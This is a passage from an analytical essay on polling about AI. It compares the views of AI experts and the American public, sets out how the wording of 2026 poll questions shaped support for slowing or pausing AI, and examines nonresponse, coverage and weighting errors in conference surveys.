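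Experts' answers differed most by employer when the question was about companies. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. Experts in business were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% against 55%), though that difference is barely larger than chance could produce with about 210 people from business. Pew's business category covers any private employer, so it includes both people who build models at AI laboratories and people who use them at banks.

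### Knowledge, self-interest or selection?

One explanation for the gap between experts and the public is that the experts know more about AI. 98% of them had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. They also thought Americans encounter AI in daily life far more often than Americans themselves reported. Many people had not formed an opinion, and a third of the public was unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Pew's Eileen Yam compared these people to undecided voters.

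Uncertainty accounts for little of the gap. Excluding people who were unsure, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit personally from AI, a gap of 48 points instead of 52. On the question about jobs, excluding them makes the gap larger.

Knowing more about AI also doesn't always make people more hopeful. In the Grace and Field surveys, researchers who had thought more about the risks of advanced AI, or knew more AI safety terms, tended to be more worried. And understanding how neural networks learn gives a person no special insight into whether the economy will create enough new jobs by 2044.

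Self-interest is another possible cause of the gap, since the experts' careers depend on the success of AI. The 76% who expected to benefit personally may have been right about their own prospects, but people who do well out of a technology may find it easier to believe that everyone will. If money were the main reason for the gap, however, experts in business should be much more hopeful than academics. The difference was only eight points, and academics were still 38 points above the public. Academics have interests too, such as research grants and their students' job prospects, but the experts did not protect their own trade in their answers. Half of them expected fewer jobs for software engineers, about the same share as the public.

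The gap may also come from selection, because people who love a subject are more likely to study it and speak about it at conferences. The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that people who thought AI was harmful might not enter the field, and Yam agreed, adding that they might not have stayed in it.

Selection also affects the sample's demographics. The experts were mostly men, 40% were under 30 and half were Asian. In the public sample, about 22% of men, 21% of adults under 30 and 31% of Asian adults (English speakers only) expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% overall. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects the experts' demographics rather than their knowledge of AI. But even the 31% among Asian adults is 25 points below the experts' 56%. If women had made up half of the expert sample and answered as the women in it did, the 56% would have fallen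 only to about 50%. Pew could estimate the effect more exactly by reweighting the public's answers to match the experts' age, sex, education and ethnicity.

Nonresponse is unlikely to have created the gap by itself. About 12% of the people on Pew's list answered, and 56% of those were positive. For the whole list to be no more positive than the public, only about 12% of the people who did not answer could be positive, a smaller share than among the public. A smaller bias is quite possible. If 40% of the people who did not answer were positive, the figure for the whole list would be 42%, and the gap would still be large.

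The survey can't separate knowledge from selection because it reached people after they had chosen the field. Researchers could separate the two by surveying students when they begin studying AI and again a few years later. If the students start out as hopeful as Pew's experts, selection is the better explanation. If they become hopeful as they learn, knowledge or career interest is more likely. Comparing students who later leave AI with those who stay would help distinguish the effect of knowledge from that of career interest.

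Even when the wording is identical, the two groups may also picture different things when they read "artificial intelligence". Yam told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of Americans who explained their views on AI's risks in their own words brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A researcher may think first of software that reads medical scans. Pew's questions about particular uses have less of this problem, but the gap persists there. For example, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought that AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers.

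### An earlier comparison, from 2019

Before Pew's survey, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. The team compared them with 2,000 American adults who had answered similar questions in 2018.

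The main subject was trust. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

| Organisation | Researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| US military | 0.73 (only those working in the US) | 1.56 |

Researchers gave their highest trust ratings, above 2, to scientific associations and research organisations run by several governments. They trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other technology companies. Among the American companies, both researchers and the public trusted Facebook least.

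The comparison is looser than Pew's. The researchers came from many countries, so a German professor's opinion of the United Nations, for example, was included in the comparison with Americans. The questions also differed. The public rated its confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI, while the researchers rated their trust in organisations that could "strongly shape" advanced AI. The result for the military is more reliable, because Zhang and colleagues counted only researchers working in the United States. It is also evidence that experts are not more trusting in general.

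Researchers and the public both ranked data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the top five problems that companies and governments should manage carefully. Researchers rated unemployment caused by technology as less important than the public did, and Pew found the same difference five years later. Researchers also gave less importance to making AI systems safe and consistent with human values, although 68% of them wanted AI safety to have higher priority than it had at the time. A researcher can want more work on safety and still consider it less important than the public does.

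### Paired surveys since 2024

Pew's surveys in February and June 2026 covered only the public. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of the public expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71% by June. If the experts' 2024 figure of 39% still held, the gap would have grown from 25 points to 32, but that figure predates AI agents that could do long stretches of programming work. *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* (Renbarger, 2026) reviews 13 recent polls and still uses the 2024 figures to argue that experts and the public live in "entirely different realities".

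*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also asked AI researchers and the public the same questions, in this case about AI that might have experiences of its own. The public leaned towards regulating now, with an average of 0.81 on a scale where zero is neutral, while researchers were almost neutral (−0.09). The agreement Pew found on regulation therefore doesn't extend to every kind of rule.

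*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful newer study on jobs. It reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. Pew's sample, by contrast, contained few people who study labour markets for a living. The experts in the newer study disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive. This weakens the idea that the public would come round to the AI experts' view of jobs if it understood the technology better. The experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

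The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave of a panel in which AI experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records answer questions about catastrophe. Repeated waves could show whether the views of experts and the public are moving closer together or further apart, which Pew's single expert survey can't do.

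## National polls on the pace of AI, September and October 2026

Pew's 2024 comparison did not cover the pace of AI. In September 2026, at least six pollsters asked the American public about it, most of them in the two weeks or so after Amodei called for a slowdown. Support for restraint ranged from 48% for a pause to 68% for a bill combining a pause with a ban. Differences between the questions probably explain much of that range.

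### Random panels and volunteer panels

National pollsters control who receives the questions and adjust the answers to match a population whose make-up they know, two things conference pollsters can rarely do.

For each AP-NORC poll, NORC surveys a sample of AmeriSpeak, a panel of randomly selected people who have agreed to answer surveys regularly. Because NORC chooses whom to invite, people can't join just because they love or hate AI. Pew Research Center (2026) uses a similar panel and interviews some members by telephone, which helps it reach people who are rarely online. Until 2024, Pew surveyed its panel entirely online and gave tablets and data plans to members without home internet.

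NORC also weights the answers, as Pew does. Suppose half of a country's adults went to college, but 700 of a poll's 1,000 respondents did. The pollster counts each of those 700 as about 0.7 of a person and each of the remaining 300 as about 1.7. If 60% of the college group and 70% of the others think AI is moving too fast, the raw figure is 63% and the weighted figure is 65%. AP-NORC (2026) weights by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

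YouGov weighted its volunteers' answers to the CBS poll by nearly the same list. Weighting can make up for a shortage of older men, but if the older men who volunteer are unusually fond of computers, it can't correct for that, because no census records it.

### Five wordings side by side

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported the AP-NORC results in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* covers an Ipsos poll for the news agency Reuters. Public First, a British research firm, polled six countries for Politico. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, gives the dates and samples for that poll. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the Data for Progress poll.

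| Poll | When and whom | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 US adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 US adults | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55%, 13% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | AI is advanced enough, so pause to reduce the risks, or continue for the sake of major benefits | US: 48%, 31%. Pause in all six: 45–51% |
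| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 US adults | Options included slowing AI down and stopping it completely | Slowing preferred; very few for stopping |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September, over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently | 68%, 25% |

People can complain that AI has moved "too fast" without wanting anyone to intervene. Those who call a slowdown "a good thing" may still disagree about who would slow AI down and by how much. The CBS result is the best evidence that the public distinguishes slowing AI from stopping it, because the same respondents could choose between the two.

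In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good. This is lower than AP-NORC's 64%, but a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer, and about 81% of the rest thought a slowdown would be good. AP-NORC offered people who were fairly content a middle answer, "about right", which 27% chose. The Reuters/Ipsos poll had no obvious answer for people with that view.

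Some news coverage reported Politico's results imprecisely. Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη*, a Greek report, says that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but gives figures of 51% for Britain and 45% for Germany. In the United States, 48% wanted a pause and 22% didn't know, so supporters were a plurality. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes the other 31% as wanting development to continue "unabated", although the option they chose mentioned benefits and did not mention an absence of rules.

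The six countries' answers were very close, but all six are rich Western democracies, and even countries like these differ on other questions. In a nine-country survey reported in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). This doesn't contradict Politico's results, because people can feel positive about a technology and still want it to develop more slowly, but the 45–51% can't be assumed to hold worldwide.

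### Benefits, rivals and bills

The clearest test of wording comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American group that studies and polls on the regulation of advanced AI. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results:

| Policies offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
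| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the same respondents were offered a different alternative. The ban would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe, so it was a pause. The institute reasonably concluded that the 63% were mostly objecting to having no rules.

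In the Data for Progress poll, 68% supported the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before, but respondents could only support or oppose it. Some of them might have preferred mandatory testing if the pollster had offered it. The question also joined two policies, so a voter who wanted to ban superintelligence but not to pause present work had to accept or reject both. The result shows that the bill's main ideas don't put most voters off, which is useful for a campaign, but not that 68% prefer a pause to milder rules.

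People are probably more likely to support a pause when the question states its purpose. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause "until safety is proven". Politico asked respondents to weigh reduced risks against major benefits, and fewer than half chose the pause, even though the news was far more alarming by then.

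Poll results on international competition seem to conflict. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But CBS News found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China does.

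The CBS question didn't force people to give anything up. Someone can want both to beat China and to develop AI safely, and a pollster who asks about each aim separately will find majorities for both. A forced choice shows which aim people would sacrifice, though hardly anyone wants to vote against "safely and responsibly." A fairer question would state a tradeoff, for example by asking whether the United States should slow down even if China doesn't.

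Politico came closer to this by asking whether people would accept their own country falling behind in exchange for safety. Magyar Nemzet's *Ennyien rettegnek attól, hogy a mesterséges intelligencia elpusztítja az emberiséget* (2026), a Hungarian report, puts the share who would at 53% in both Canada and Britain. Neither country leads the field, so their citizens may feel they have less to lose. Nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

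### Does it matter who pays?

News organisations paid for four of the five polls in the first table. Data for Progress is a progressive think tank, and people on the left wrote the bill. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both want stricter rules. These affiliations alone don't show that advocates' polls exaggerate support for restraint.

One September poll doesn't fit that pattern. It was commissioned for an organisation launched that month by Alex Bores, whom AI companies had opposed when he ran for Congress in New York. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters polled thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points below the AP-NORC figure. AI also ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

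Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed. Few people would argue against having an off switch, and the question didn't mention possible drawbacks. The institute published its full wording, so readers can judge the question for themselves.

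Loaded wording also has less effect than critics sometimes assume. In 2023, YouGov asked again how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, this time without material that could have primed them to worry, including an earlier question about a pause. About 46% were very or somewhat concerned, almost the same as before.

### A long rise and a small September change

Reuters/Ipsos, Gallup and Pew have each repeated some of their questions. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a second Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October. 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), a Taiwanese report, reports that the poll included 4,506 adults, 3,526 of them registered voters. The other series in this table come from Pew and from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which describes Gallup's yearly surveys with Bentley University.

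| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |
| The US government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49% in August 2025 | 57% in October 2026 |
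| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 | 52% in June 2026 |

Only the first row compares August with September, and it is weak evidence of a jump. The September poll has a three-point margin of error, and the August poll has a margin of error too, so a three-point rise could easily be chance. The 39% was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but the series covers only a few months. The Hugging Face break-in had become public over the summer, so the August figure may already reflect some of its effect.

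Concern about the pace of AI doesn't seem to have jumped either. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's late September figure was nearly the same, at 64%. Hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was undecided, so people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have chosen "about right" or "too slow" instead. YouGov (2026) had reported a higher figure, 71%, in early May.

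In July 2023, 72% of respondents to a YouGov poll already preferred slowing AI development, while 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to BusinessWorld. That is almost the same as the 62% of voters who feared a loss of control in October 2026, though the two polls used different wording and surveyed different groups.

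The long rise in general concern therefore seems to have happened mostly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. The trend in Gallup's figures depends on the starting year. The share seeing more harm than good rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, but it was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, because attitudes improved for two years and then soured again.

Some worries about AI have grown since 2025, most clearly those about jobs and the use of AI in war. An Associated Press poll published in mid-September found that about two thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half the year before, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

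A month of warnings about extinction moved opinion little, even though about 69% of the September Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who already thought AI was moving too fast had no stronger answer to give, but questions that measure intensity might have picked up a change. CNN found that three quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, according to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI, Want More Federal Oversight* (2026). Repeating that question in 2027 would show whether the fear of September lasted.

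### Worry and priorities

A quarter of registered voters think human extinction from AI is likely but don't rank AI among their two most important issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In its early-summer survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI in their top two issues.

Voters who don't name AI among their top issues may still care about it. A voter who has trouble paying rent may use both choices on the cost of living and health care, just as researchers who gave a substantial chance of catastrophe could name misinformation as their single greatest worry. Voters may also doubt that any candidate would do anything about AI. Still, the result suggests that politicians who ignore the 64% who say "too fast" risk less than that figure implies.

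Respondents rank AI higher as a concern when they can choose more issues and are asked about a longer period. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

### Party and age

In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the bill, a smaller gap than one might expect for a proposal from Sanders.

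Partisan differences may have widened during 2026. In YouGov's poll at the turn of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was moving "too quickly", a five-point gap. By late September Trump had come out against a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. The pollsters and samples differ, however, and CBS found in mid-September that views of AI did not closely follow party. Renbarger notes that Republicans used to be the warier party, but that the two parties' views had converged by 2025.

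Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. AP-NORC found more concern about pace among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite, with 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those aged 65 or over more concerned than excited. In the YouGov poll, 28% of people under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older people.

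Recruitment may explain some of this. AP-NORC and Gallup choose their panel members at random, while YouGov and the AI Policy Institute rely on volunteers. Young people who sign up to answer online surveys may like technology more than others their age, and weighting by age wouldn't correct for that. But the pollsters also asked about different things, and a 25-year-old might enjoy using AI while worrying about where it leads. A pollster could separate these explanations by asking both kinds of panel the same questions in the same week.

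### Trust in companies and government

In September, 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Republicans were the most likely to trust businesses, but their share also fell, from 41% to 35%.

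Americans want the government to do more about AI but don't have much faith in it. In 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. Trump had just announced that six leading companies had accepted voluntary safety principles, with no stated penalty for breaking them.

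In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but Democrats have not gained much from this dissatisfaction. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

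## How far a conference sample can be trusted, and what it shows about change

The number of answers is a poor guide to how far a conference poll can be trusted. The table compares the main cases and one early example, an anonymous paper questionnaire that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave to participants at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011 (described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The last column gives the widest group that each result can reasonably describe.

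| Case | Frame | Answers | Response rate | Kind of question | Widest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011 | Participants | 35 | 41% | Date of human-level AI | That conference |
| Dreamforce interviews, 2026 | None | 9 | Unknown | Open questions | The nine people |
| Cerebral Valley, London, 2026 | Summit guests | 57 | Unknown | Whether AI is in a bubble | The guests, loosely |
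| leogao at NeurIPS, 2025 | Passers-by | 115 | Unknown | What AGI stands for | People walking the halls |
| Game developers, November 2026 | None (open invitation) | 2,600 | Unknown | General mood | Readers of GDC and games trade sites |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Guest list | 59 | Unknown | Probabilities and priorities | The guests |
| Harvard talk, 2026 | Audience of about 180 | 89 matched | About 50% | Risk, before and after | That audience |
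| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | Forecasts, risk, preferred pace | Authors at those venues |
| UCL survey, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 | 4% | Greatest worry, attitudes | Those authors |
| Pew experts, 2024 | Presenters and authors at 21 conferences, US only | 1,013 | 12% | Mood, expected effects | Such people in the US |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Unknown | 103 | Unknown | Greatest danger, preferred pace | The 103 respondents |

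Chance error is the easiest kind of error to calculate. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 98 points divided by the square root of the number of answers. That gives 13 points for the 57 people in London, 10 for the 103 in the Cybernews survey and 2 for the 2,778 in the Expert Survey.

The margin of error shrinks when the sample is a large part of the group. In 2011, 35 of about 85 participants answered, which cuts the margin from 17 points to 13. If everybody had answered, it would have been zero. This applies only to describing that conference, and the other 50 answers would have helped very little in estimating the views of researchers elsewhere.

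### The people who did not answer

Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Out of every 100 researchers they contacted, 15 answered, and about nine of those 15 gave 5% or more. If none of the 85 who didn't answer would have given 5% or more, the share among all the researchers contacted would be 9%. If all of them would have, it would be 94%.

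The answers do not rule out either extreme. For the UCL survey, in which 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, the same calculation gives a range of 2% to 98%.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) think pollsters should publish a "total margin of error" that includes error from nonresponse as well as chance. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, the 58% could be as much as 49 points too high. The usual margin would be 2 points.

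The worst case is far too pessimistic for most purposes, though, because it requires everyone who didn't respond to hold the same view. Election polls also have many nonrespondents, but they don't usually miss by 49 points. It is more useful to ask how much more willing to respond one side would have to be to distort the result.

In a discussion of Grace's summary of the survey, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how much uneven response rates could distort a result in which 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, the true share would be only about 20%. He thought so large a difference implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences in response between groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5 to one. With a ratio of that size,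 the true share could be 30% or 50%, depending on whether concerned researchers were more or less likely to answer.

Applying his method to the 58% gives the following ranges.

| Assumption about how willing the two sides were to answer | True share for the whole list |
|---|---|
| Equally willing, so only chance matters | 56–60% |
| One side up to 1.5 times as willing | 48–67% |
| One side up to 3 times as willing | 32–81% |
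| Nothing assumed | 9–94% |

The second row seems the most reasonable to me. Its range is wide enough to make "a majority of AI researchers" uncertain, but it still clearly shows that a large share of these authors take the danger seriously. The critic Christiano was answering was harder to satisfy, and pointed out that several leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% before they publish a survey.

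### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for this error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the gap between a sample's average and the true average of the whole group is always the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the group who answered. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's opinions vary. For a yes-or-no question, its maximum is 0.5, when the group is evenly split. The correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion is ρ. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and positive if people with the opinion are more likely to answer.

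Suppose ρ is 0.05, which most social scientists would call tiny, and σ is 0.5. With a response rate of 15%, the square root is about 2.4 and the error about 6 points. With a rate of 4%, the square root is about 4.9 and the error about 12 points. So the UCL survey could be twice as far from the truth as the Expert Survey, even though it has about 1,500 more answers.

Meng also converts this error into the size of an equally accurate random sample. With a correlation of 0.05, that size is at most about 71 people for a survey with a 15% response rate and about 17 for one with a 4% response rate. The number of people invited makes almost no difference.

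Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. If 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, had reported their choice, and the correlation between reporting and supporting Trump had been only −0.005, the result would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Such a poll would have a tiny margin of error around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

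*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from India in 2021 with the country's vaccination records. The larger survey, which typically had about 25,000 respondents, overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller, with about 2,700, overstated it by 14.

The comparison between the Expert Survey and the UCL survey assumes that the correlation between people's opinions and whether they answered was the same in both. This is a strong assumption, because the same correlation implies a more lopsided response when fewer people answer. In an evenly split group with a 15% response rate, a correlation of 0.05 means that about 17% of one side and 13% of the other answered. With a 4% response rate, it means about 5% and 3%. If one side had instead been 1.3 times as willing to answer in both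 surveys, both results would be off by about 6 points.

The low response rate therefore does not prove that the UCL survey is worse, but there is some reason to suspect it. The Expert Survey paid $50, which gave people a reason to answer unrelated to their opinion of AI. The UCL team offered nothing, so interest in the subject probably played a larger part in who answered.

### Which checks narrow the range

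Nobody can calculate the correlation between answering and opinion from the survey itself, because everyone in the sample answered. Meng could estimate it for the 2016 election only because the votes were counted afterwards. There will never be a count of what all AI researchers think about extinction, so the best available evidence is indirect.

Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias by using public information to compare random samples of 369 people who answered their survey and 589 who did not. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as invitees overall. Most of the characteristics they examined had no significant link with forecasts or expected outcomes. This makes a large error less likely, but respondents and nonrespondents with the same job, country and citation count may still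 hold different views about AI.

In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and then left. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall only from 58% to about 49%. AI Impacts adds that these people could see only the first three pages before having to give an answer, and that only the third mentioned extinction. This calculation doesn't cover the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

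Varying the payment could also help test the sample. If a higher payment brings in more people and their answers differ, the original sample was probably biased. Grace reports that offering $100 in 2022 did not raise the response rate and may have lowered it, so money may not be enough to reach nonrespondents. AI Impacts has suggested offering much larger sums to part of the sample.

### People missing from the list

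A perfect response rate does not correct for leaving people off the survey list. The resulting coverage error equals the share of the target population missing from the list, multiplied by the difference in opinion between people on it and people off it. If conference authors made up a fifth of everyone who builds AI systems, and 40% of them wanted a slowdown compared with 50% of the others, a complete survey of authors would underestimate support for a slowdown in the whole group by 8 points.

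Four groups are most likely to be missing:

- **Staff of closed laboratories.** Author lists now miss many of the people working on the newest models. They might be more worried than others because they see unreleased systems, or less worried because their income depends on them.
- **Engineers who do not publish.** Author lists leave them out by design. Pew's list reached a few of them through speakers at trade events.
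- **People outside rich countries.** Visas and air fares keep some researchers away from the venue, which affects interviews on the floor more than surveys of authors. But author lists contain only people whose papers were accepted, and a questionnaire in English may put off others.
- **People priced out.** Ticket prices like Cerebral Valley's discourage students and independent researchers. Again, lists of authors suffer less from this, because a co-author who stays at home is still on the list.

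The resulting error is hard to estimate, but differences between the groups that surveys do reach offer some guidance. Business and academic experts differed by only 8 points on Pew's question about AI's effect on the country, and the Expert Survey's median extinction estimate was the same for both groups. These figures suggest moderate errors on most questions, but staff at a handful of laboratories could differ from others in industry.

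For some polls, it is unclear who was left out. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, notes that coverage error is not well defined for samples without a frame, which is a list of the people who could be chosen. The Dreamforce interviews had no such list, so nobody can say exactly who was missing.

### Margins of error on samples that nobody drew

Pollsters disagree about whether GDC and Pew should have attached margins of error to their non-random samples. Langer (2026) quoted AAPOR's warning that a margin of sampling error on a sample of volunteers "is misleading". But guidance from AAPOR (2016) lists four common ways to state the precision of such samples, including the ordinary formula for a random sample.

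Resampling recalculates the result many times from random selections of the answers already collected. Taylor series linearization estimates how much a weighted result would vary. A Bayesian credible interval is a range of values that are plausible under a statistical model, and AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) warns readers not to mistake it for a margin of error.

None of these methods can detect from the answers alone that the volunteers were unrepresentative. An interval of three points around GDC's 55% might fairly describe how much the figure would vary if the survey were repeated with similar respondents, but it is not a range that probably contains the figure for all game developers.

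Weighting can correct only part of the problem. It could restore the balance between industry and academia in the Expert Survey, but it could not correct for industry respondents being unusually worried. Meng shows that uneven weights increase the error unless they reduce the correlation enough to compensate. According to OPRE, the chance that a given volunteer takes part is unknowable, so weights based on it rely on strong assumptions.

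When surveys are checked against known facts, random samples mostly prove more accurate. *The Accuracy of Measurements* tested American surveys on 50 measures and found that random samples were the most accurate and volunteer panels the least. Dutwin (2025) reports that volunteer samples often match national benchmarks but are less stable for subgroups, such as Hispanic Americans and adults under 30. He runs NORC's AmeriSpeak, which competes with volunteer panels, but his point about subgroups matters for conferences because the most interesting comparisons, such as safety researchers against founders, often depend on 10 or 20 people on each side.

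### When the crowd changes and opinions don't

A poll can also show a large change in opinion when nobody has changed their mind, for example if a conference that began as a meeting of specialists later attracts many people from companies that use AI.

| Group | First year | Think AI is moving too fast | Five years later | Think AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 2,000 | 20% | 2,500 | 20% |
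| People from other companies | 500 | 60% | 7,500 | 60% |
| Everyone | 2,500 | 28% | 10,000 | 50% |

A newspaper could accurately report that the share of attendees who think AI is moving too fast has risen from 28% to 50%, but not that attendees have become more worried. The overall share can rise even when concern falls among both specialists and others, if the mix of attendees changes. If concern had fallen to 15% among specialists and 55% among the others, the total would still have risen to 45%.

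Organisers can correct for a changing mix of attendees by holding it fixed. Applying the later percentages (15% for specialists and 55% for others) to the first year's 2,000 specialists and 500 others gives an overall figure of 23%, down from 28% in the first year. To make this correction, an organiser has to ask what kind of work people do and publish the results for each group.

Whether a shift in survey results counts as a real change depends on what the survey is meant to measure. If it is meant to describe the field, a shift caused by younger researchers replacing older ones is a real change in the field's opinion, but it is not evidence that new arguments or events persuaded anyone.

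Comparing two years cancels out a survey's bias only if the bias stays constant, and it may not. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that most German surveys understated COVID-19 vaccination in the first months of the campaign, while later ones mostly overstated it, so a comparison of early and later surveys would have exaggerated the trend. Similarly, after a month of frightening news about AI, worried researchers might be more likely to open a survey invitation, and the survey could then record a jump in concern that came partly from who answered.

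### Which changes survive the test

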